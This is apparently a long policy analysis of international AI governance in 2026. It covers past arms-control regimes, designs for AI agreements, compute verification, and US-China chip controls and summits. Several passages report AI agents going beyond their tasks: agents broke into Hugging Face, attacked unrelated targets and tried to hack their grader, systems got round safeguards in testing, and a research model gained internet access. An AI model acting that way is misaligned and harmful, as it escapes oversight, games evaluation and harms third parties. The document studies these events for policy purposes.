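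The case shows that a promise is worth little if nobody checks whether it is kept. It doesn't show that an open biological arms race would have been safer, or that denying the Soviet Union technology would have worked better, because Soviet scientists had studied these weapons since the 1920s. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could object to inspections on the same grounds.

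### The ozone treaty and the human genome

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best record of the four regimes. CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later to end it. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty lists.

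Members couldn't trade the chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years and money to convert their factories. Chemical companies expected to profit from substitutes, so they competed to replace the dangerous product.

Governments report their own figures, but outside scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China without inspecting any factories. The Chinese government moved against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

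Restraint also required little sacrifice. American officials had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if few other countries did, because fewer people would get skin cancer. A country that cheated got cheap insulating foam but no military advantage.

The Human Genome Project is the closest of the four to distributed development. Between 1990 and 2003, laboratories in six countries, including the United States and China, read almost all of the three billion letters of human DNA. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within 24 hours. Anyone could look at the public database to check whether a laboratory complied.

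This openness didn't prevent a race. In 1998 the company Celera set out to finish first, using the public data as well as its own, and the public project sped up to keep the genome from becoming private property. The race produced the first draft sooner and endangered nobody.

Celera also provided a natural test of the delay claim. For up to two years, it restricted the use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. The economist Heidi Williams compared these with genes that were public from the start and found that Celera's genes had 20 to 30 per cent less subsequent research and product development. A state that keeps AI research secret differs from a company selling a database, but both limit other scientists' ability to build on the work.

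| Regime | What members shared | How others checked | Did racing slow? | Did useful work spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty and agency | Civil nuclear technology | Inspections, seals, samples | Fewer entrants, but the leaders sped up | Yes, though it helped some weapons programmes |
| Biological weapons ban | A promise and some scientific exchange | No inspections | In the US, but not in the Soviet Union | Yes, mostly independently of the treaty |
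| Montreal Protocol | Rules, money and substitutes | National reports and air measurements | Companies raced to make substitutes | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Data within 24 hours | A public database | No, a company joined in | Yes, and faster than with restricted data |

The regimes did best where cheating was easy to detect and brought little advantage. With powerful AI, cheating might be hard to detect and bring a large advantage, so designers of AI agreements have to make it easier to detect or less rewarding.

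### Five designs for AI

Most proposals borrow from these regimes or from joint scientific projects such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposals differ in who holds power and in what members have to prove.

| Design | Who decides | Who gets access | What members or inspectors check | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection body | Member states, through a board | Each country keeps its own models | Chips, data centres and large training runs | A hidden data centre, or a breach that nobody punishes |
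| Joint laboratory of rivals | A council of the states that fund it | Members | That nobody runs a secret project on the side | A member leaves with what it has learned |
| Access tiers | Suppliers, under agreed rules | Countries that accept matching duties | Use, security and openness | A supplier cuts access for political reasons |
| Middle-power project | Founding states and the managers they appoint | Members, perhaps according to contribution | Contributions and protection of shared secrets | It never reaches the frontier |
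| Open weights | The developer | Anyone with enough chips | Outsiders can test the model, but nobody checks users | Misuse that nobody can reverse |

An inspection body would work in roughly five steps:

1. Member states agree on what they must report, such as every data centre above a certain size and every training run above a certain amount of computation.
2. Each state makes its declaration.
3. Inspectors compare the declarations with chip makers' sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use.
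4. They visit sites to check what the chips have been doing.
5. They report discrepancies to a board, and the members decide on a penalty.

The nuclear regime has struggled most with the last step. The United States and China can both veto penalties in the UN Security Council, so an agreement between them would need consequences that don't depend on the Council. For example, each might be free to resume a suspended project if the other broke the rules.

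A joint laboratory would remove one reason for racing, because its members would all receive the results. CERN shows that many governments can run a large laboratory together, but its physics has no obvious military use. The fusion project ITER is a closer test because its partners include the United States, Russia and China. They planned to start it in 2016, but now expect research to begin no earlier than 2034. Rivals sharing an AI laboratory would also need inspectors, because each would worry that another member was running a better project in secret. The Baruch Plan for atomic energy would have made one agency responsible for both research and inspection.

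Frazier's proposed access tiers require less trust at the start. At the lowest level, countries would share basic research facilities and harmless datasets with few conditions. Those that wanted more advanced capabilities would have to be more open about their own work and accept technical monitoring and regular inspections. Good behaviour would earn them preferential access to scarce chips, and violations would have consequences. Frazier thinks close allies could begin with bilateral deals and admit others later.

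Like the Montreal Protocol, the scheme gives countries a material reason to join. Its weak point is that it relies on the supplier to keep its promise. Frazier admits that members would give up some control over their AI, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is a reason to doubt that Washington would do so for long. To be credible, the scheme would have to bind the supplier too, perhaps by requiring it to give long notice before cutting anyone off.

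### A shared project for middle powers

Countries that don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers could build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests a few core laboratories, computing spread across member states, and appointed managers who are free to act quickly. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive licences in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

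The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share one bill instead of paying ten. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computer for it will cost $20.6 billion. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

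Both numbers make the project look more feasible than it is. The 87 include people who left for American laboratories and may not want to come back. The blueprint projected a cost of about $1.1 billion per run for 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion. A podcast summary by Reed estimates the cost of a joint "moonshot" at about $500 billion, although that may cover much more than one computer. The project would also run on American chips at first, so the US government could still delay it.

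It could either intensify racing or ease it. A third contender would tend to narrow the gap at the front, which increases the danger in the safety-speed model. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and push other laboratories to behave better. They argue more convincingly that a group of governments with different interests would find it harder than a single government to agree to withhold a model from everyone else.

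Reed describes a cheaper strategy in which middle powers supply parts, manufacturing and data centres to an American-led industry in return for access to its models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that many countries will combine such deals with modest models of their own, often adapted from open ones, in case they lose access. This combination costs less than a frontier project and would leave a country with a working model during another shutdown like June's.

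### Spreading models and authority

Releasing a model's weights openly spreads its capability furthest, because nobody can recall them. Outside researchers can then examine the model for faults, but criminals can also remove its safeguards.

Published models also let more developers join the race, which tends to narrow the gap between the leaders. One counterargument is that open release makes winning less valuable. If everyone will have a similar model in six months, a government has less reason to take risks to finish a month ahead. This argument holds only while open models stay close to the best closed ones, and only if a lead of a few months can't bring a decisive advantage.

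Abecassis and colleagues doubt that open releases can be a permanent solution. They expect security agencies to press for restrictions as the models become more dangerous, and they note that some licences forbid military use. A middle course is to publish most models and hold back those that fail an agreed safety test, but this again requires a tester that rivals trust.

Authority over AI can be shared without sharing model weights. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. The bodies had largely the same priorities, including accountability, data protection and preparing workers, but pursued them in different ways. On transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who approve automated decisions, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision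 about them. Turbov argues that governments should accept different rules that achieve the same purpose, so that they can cooperate without waiting for a single treaty.

This could help a medical AI company that wants to sell in several regions. It offers much less protection against an arms race, because policy documents show what institutions intend, not what military programmes do. A government can sincerely support transparent welfare decisions while secretly training a model for cyberattacks.

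### The case that China would cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that an AI treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. Dodge and Hochberg add that China has a motive to propose limits, since it is behind and would gain from anything that slows the leader. They cite Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms control. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, would have strengthened their case.

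They also think AI is unsuited to a treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that inspectors could see. They point to the weapons programmes that Atoms for Peace helped. They propose instead that the United States deny China and its partners chips, tools, software, cloud access and talent.

The historical record is mixed. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty worked for two decades before Russia broke it and the United States left in 2019. The CFC-11 episode shows that the Chinese government will sometimes correct a violation once outsiders can prove it.

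Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power is not open to inspections or ceilings, yet their own remedy is strict controls on it, including on chips already sold. A government would have to find those chips to enforce the controls. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that denying China chips works where chips are made, which the United States and its allies control, while a treaty needs access to buildings in China. That is a real advantage, but it lasts only as long as China needs foreign factories, which they put at five to ten years.

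Some safety rules are worth keeping even if rivals don't adopt them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a country that drops its safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. A government could therefore keep rules against those dangers without a treaty. It would need a treaty mainly for rules that would put it at a disadvantage if it followed them alone, such as a limit on training larger models.

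### Can inspectors check without seeing the weights?

Even honest governments may refuse inspections. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, reports that China can't accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. The United States has little reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Both also worry that an inspector could steal the weights.

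Researchers have looked for ways around this. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that AI chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but it changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner to account for the fingerprints recorded on them. They could then repeat short stretches of the declared training on a computer that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

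Inspectors wouldn't need to look at many chips. If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre had been used for a forbidden model and inspectors checked 60 at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would miss any in an undeclared building. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, so a government would struggle to hide it from satellites. The government could more easily disguise the cluster as an ordinary data centre or split the work between smaller ones.

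Smuggling makes this harder. An inspectorate starting work tomorrow would not know the location of a very large number of the chips in China, so it would need an amnesty or a long search before it could learn much from its samples.

In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six largely separate methods of checking large AI projects. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to break them. Simpler tools are closer to use. In December 2025, for example, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

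The human methods deserve more attention, since a defector exposed Biopreparat when satellites and intelligence reports had failed to. Large AI projects also employ many people who understand what they are building. But a state that controls where its engineers travel, as China does, makes it harder for them to tell anyone.

By late 2026, governments had made more progress on testing models than on verifying promises. A test can show that a declared model refuses to help with a weapon, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared model. Chatham House says that most regulators also lack the computers and experts to test frontier models independently, and depend on what developers report or let them see. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which is less than the big laboratories spend in a week.

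These gaps make a complete ban on a particular kind of research unenforceable for now. A narrower deal on very large training runs in declared data centres looks more feasible, because a violation would need so many chips. The deal would still become harder to police each year as developers learn to do more with less computation.

### Slow decisions

International bodies usually need agreement among governments that want different things. Chatham House warns that at the UN this tends to produce whatever text the least willing member will accept. It thinks serious AI governance may come only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency did strengthen its inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear work, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol after news of the ozone hole.

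News of the Antarctic ozone hole came in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, without a new treaty. An AI agreement could copy this by fixing the goals in the treaty and leaving the thresholds to a technical committee. But in 28 months, AI developers would release several generations of models while diplomats were still discussing the first.

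### What governments have agreed

Governments called more urgently for common rules in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that capable systems had got round safeguards during testing and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

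President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers for talks on 9 November. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) prints in full. The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also promise to publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive, share warnings about serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to having a way to shut down their models, including during training. They also commit to supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them wide discretion to refuse.

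The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signers, which includes six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration stayed open for signature, and the Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face are among the companies on both lists. The Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list.

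*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussion, though. The text sets no deadlines and no shared limit on acceptable risk. The Dutch version adds verification to the Canadian version's list of urgent tasks but doesn't say how anyone would do it. The call could still make incidents and test results easier to compare, but it doesn't restrain either of the two governments whose rivalry is at issue.

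Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal. In Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

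The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes two new UN bodies that could help, though neither can compel a government or a company to do anything. A scientific panel is meant to give every country the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue to give each of them a say.

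The Barbados meeting also took up the delay claim, which most safety declarations ignore. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies pay for regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries at least a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The pools are still only a proposal, but they would do more for a university in the Caribbean than an agreement on frontier models would, and they don't depend on good relations between the United States and China.

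American policy was moving in a different direction. In September, President Trump had brought together leading technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### When cooperation shuts others out

Cooperation among allies can look like a fortress to the countries outside it. Through CoCom, allies cooperated to maintain an embargo on the Soviet Union. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, a current American-led group, as organized around supply-chain security and economic advantage instead of shared democratic values. Its members may gain reliable access to chips, but excluded countries have a new reason to build their own chip industries.

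In July 2025 China proposed an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour, and a Chinese official could make a similar charge against Pax Silica. Two rival groups might share research generously among their own members and still race against each other.

The Montreal Protocol also penalised outsiders, but any country could escape the penalty by accepting the same rules as everyone else. Frazier's access tiers could work that way if the conditions were public and China could meet them. If Washington intended to refuse China the chips no matter what inspections China accepted, the tiers would in effect be an export control.

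## Whether controls help or prevent a joint slowdown

The Paris Call doesn't restrain the United States or China, and AI development can't slow down for long unless both of them slow. In September 2026 some supporters of a slowdown argued that American chip controls would help bring one about. Theirs is the strongest recent defence of the controls, because they value a lead for the time it gives developers to be careful.

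### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

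The case for chip controls rests on five steps:

1. Extra time would make AI safer. In 2023 models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but current ones can.
2. Commercial competition pushes companies to hurry, so those in democratic countries need common limits. Some of these would need government support.
3. A Chinese lead would be dangerous. Projects linked to the Communist Party would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and if they avoided disaster they could dominate democracies militarily.
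4. Democracies can therefore slow down only by the size of their lead.
5. The United States should protect that lead by refusing to sell China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and by cracking down on smuggling and remote access to data centres.

Amodei also wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can find a way to verify it.

The time a slowdown gains for safety work depends on the rival's speed. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and halve their speed while China keeps its current speed. China catches up after 12 months, and the Americans have gained six months for safety work. If controls also cut China's speed by a quarter, the lead lasts 24 months and the Americans gain 12.

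Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Parekh's estimates of the American lead are shorter, ranging from three to nine months. By these figures, the United States could get the extra time only if China also slowed down, either by agreement or because it lacked chips.

The example assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. But Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. America's lead would then last longer than the example suggests, even without tighter controls.

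Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* and thinks the main American advantage is a compute lead of about nine to one. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. With Rhodium Group's ratio of six to one, it would still have 11 times as much.

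Slowing down might not lose any time overall. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A slower pace would also give American laboratories time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise erase their lead overnight.

But no single American company controls all of the country's compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, enough to make its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. China could narrow that gap by pooling its chips. Parrack's case also depends on export controls continuing to work.

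### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic would benefit from much of what Amodei proposes. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to go public. A common speed limit could make it harder for competitors to overtake, and chip controls would hold back the Chinese laboratories that offer cheaper models.

Anthropic also supported the controls before it supported a slowdown. Testifying for the company in December, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in both developing and using AI. Amodei's essay therefore gives a new reason for a policy the company already supported. The reason may still be right, but Anthropic's support for the controls is weak evidence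 that a slowdown needs them.

As part of the plan, Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whether or not other companies do the same. This does burden the company, because the evaluators could reveal embarrassing failures, but their presence would not by itself slow it down.

### Controls as a bargaining threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be prepared to threaten tighter trade limits, which they call throttling, to get a deal that slows both countries.

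For such a threat to work, several things have to be true:

1. The United States can still do China significant harm by tightening its limits.
2. China would rather slow down than suffer that harm.
3. China believes that the United States will hold back if it agrees.
4. Each country can check whether the other has slowed down.
5. The American government is willing to slow its own companies.

The first condition probably held in October 2026, when Chinese companies were still renting large amounts of American compute abroad. A threat to withdraw the H200 licences would have been weaker, because China was buying few of those chips. But the second condition is uncertain, since China can make threats of its own. Washington had already shelved one export rule partly because of China's restrictions on rare earths.

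Washington's record makes the third condition hard to meet. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The American companies paid, and the deal required nothing from China on AI safety. In October Trump obtained a trade truce without offering chips, then approved sales of the H200 chip to China about six weeks later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw nothing that the United States got in return. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably conclude that waiting for Washington to change its mind works as well as making concessions.

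The last two conditions were not met in September either. Leicht and Singer (2026) say in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the science of verification is at an early stage. They also report that Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown and that some people thought he could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating one.

Amodei needs something different from the controls than Goldstein and Salib do. He wants them to last, because they protect the lead that gives the US room to slow down. But a negotiator has to be able to offer to relax the controls, or at least promise not to tighten them further. Washington could try to do both by keeping its existing controls and bargaining only over new ones. But if the existing controls keep China behind indefinitely, they leave it in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject.

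### Why pressure might prevent a deal

China's first response to Amodei's essay was hostile. The foreign ministry dismissed the talk of danger as "fearmongering". The commerce ministry treated the essay, the work of one executive, as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate eventually while using restrictions on chips, compute and models to slow it down. His description of the plan is fair, and his reaction is what one would expect in a security dilemma.

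However, Beijing might also have rejected a slowdown proposal with no mention of chips. Its companies were behind, and an equal limit on both countries could have kept them there. Singer expects that China's position may change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, evidence of danger could do more to bring about a deal than trade pressure or reassurance.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei hasn't shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. One country could have the best model while the other had more factories, better robots or stronger cyber defences. The importance of an advantage depends on whether it works outside a test, survives countermeasures and lasts beyond the next release. This objection weakens the third step of Amodei's argument, and with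 it the rule that the United States may slow down only by the size of its lead.

Bauschard also shares the fear of a preventive attack, because China could see an overwhelming American lead as a "closing window". Tighter controls could then give safety researchers more time but also make war more likely.

Bauschard also objects, less convincingly, that Amodei fears AI will escape human control yet assumes it will obey the Chinese government. The passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities, saying that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and might dominate democracies if they kept control.

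A slowdown may also be more than the United States and China need. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Kyle Chan and Elham Tabassi discussed whether fears about human extinction were overshadowing immediate threats. The two countries could cooperate on some of these threats, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks, without first agreeing on who may lead.

### Do leaders use a lead for caution?

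A longer lead helps only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. OpenAI's recent pause shows that a top developer will sometimes stop. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use.

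OpenAI's pause is weak evidence that a lead makes developers careful. The company stopped because its containment had failed, and it resumed after eleven days. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was ahead at the time, so the pause suggests that a company doesn't need a lead to stop briefly after a serious failure. It isn't evidence that OpenAI would have stopped for six months, or that the American lead over China affected its decision.

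It is even weaker evidence about governments. A company that lets its agents attack strangers risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and it can restart training whenever it likes. A government that slows a whole industry has to worry about foreign armed forces, and may not be able to tell whether its rival has slowed too. It also has to impose the slowdown on companies that haven't had an accident.

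The evidence about governments is mostly discouraging. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't produce an agreement to limit nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that sees its lead as protection has little reason to give it up for a slowdown.

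Trump was more open to limits than this suggests. Reuters reported that he accepted the idea of guardrails in early November, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. This condition resembles Amodei's fourth step, and it means a longer lead could make some American safety rules easier to pass. It doesn't show that Trump would pass them once the lead was long enough.

### What the September summit produced

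Forecasts before Xi's visit to Washington in September were cautious. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also left room for a slowdown, adding "Don't count them out either" in its full headline.

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue just before the visit, at the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and both governments published the agreement.

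The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts and shows that China's published version calls it AI throughout. The difference does no practical harm, but it is a reason to check one government's account of an agreement against the other's.

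The agreed text gives few details. The American fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what notifications each side would give the other. A government could therefore stay silent about a dangerous failure without clearly breaking a promise. The channel could still help in an emergency, for instance if an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese network and Beijing mistook this for an attack by the US government.

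*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position gives a reason, separate from controls, for the lack of binding limits. Even if China had offered to accept inspections, the American government might have refused to be inspected itself.

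The Institute for Progress (IFP) has suggested a more ambitious use of the dialogue, in which the two governments would write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. That would meet one of the conditions for a slowdown without committing either government to slow down.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to American chips. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but the meeting went ahead.

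The two leaders were friendly in public, but the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Xi spoke of the need to build on recent progress and manage differences (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump said there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge.

The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is an American official's account of a conversation, so it deserves less confidence than a text that both governments have published.

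| Outcome | Where the account comes from | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue | Published by both governments in September | Another exchange by November |
| A channel for AI incidents | Published by both governments in September | Setting it up, with "incident" undefined |
| The name "super intelligence" | The White House; China's text says "AI" | Nothing beyond wording |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | China's summary of the September visit | Signing it as soon as possible |
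| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Bessent's interview in November | Unclear without a published text |

Bessent's wording also varied between a rule covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and one covering only major military operations. The narrower rule might require a person to approve the start of a bombing campaign but let drones choose individual targets, while the broader rule would restrict the drones too.

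In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends that idea to other weapons. It could reduce the risk of an accidental war. But neither commitment would slow the development of more capable models, because a government could keep humans in control of its weapons while training new systems as fast as it could.

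Bloomberg reported that on 19 November, during the trip, Trump also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation. Back in Washington the next day, he said that only older chips should go to China and that it would be fine if none did, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). He also spoke of negotiating a "very comprehensive deal" with Beijing, but in these remarks he did not connect looser chip rules to a slowdown in AI.

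### What the sequence can and can't settle

Tighter controls did not end the talks in the autumn of 2026, and the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons also came after two rounds of chip restrictions, in 2022 and 2023. These cases are good evidence against the claim that any new control makes cooperation impossible. But the talks have not produced a binding limit on AI development, so it is too early to say that pressure works.

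Supporters of controls could argue that they led China to negotiate. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, where China had an obvious interest in preventing further restrictions. But the September agreements came before the November rule, so the rule itself can't have caused them. Fear of such a rule might have helped, but so might the summer's AI accidents or Xi's wish for stable relations. The United States had its own reasons to want the dialogue, and Bessent had made it a priority before the summit.

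Critics could argue that China would have agreed to more without the controls. China's angry response to Amodei makes this plausible, and a government that expects new restrictions has reason to distrust promises of joint restraint. But the Trump administration did not want binding international rules either, which would be enough to explain the lack of a limit even if the controls had done no damage.

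The order of events in November doesn't settle the question either. Diplomats usually prepare for such meetings well in advance, so the understanding on military decisions may have been nearly ready before the Commerce Department acted. China may also have kept the meeting friendly because it was the host, or because it was waiting to see how strictly Washington enforced the rule. In either case, it could still reduce its cooperation later.

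The bargaining theory has not been properly tested, because the United States has not publicly offered to relax or withhold a control in return for a verified slowdown. If China accepted such an offer, that would be strong evidence that controls can provide useful leverage. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since China might distrust the offer, expect to catch up anyway or doubt that a slowdown was necessary. The next opportunity to make an offer is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
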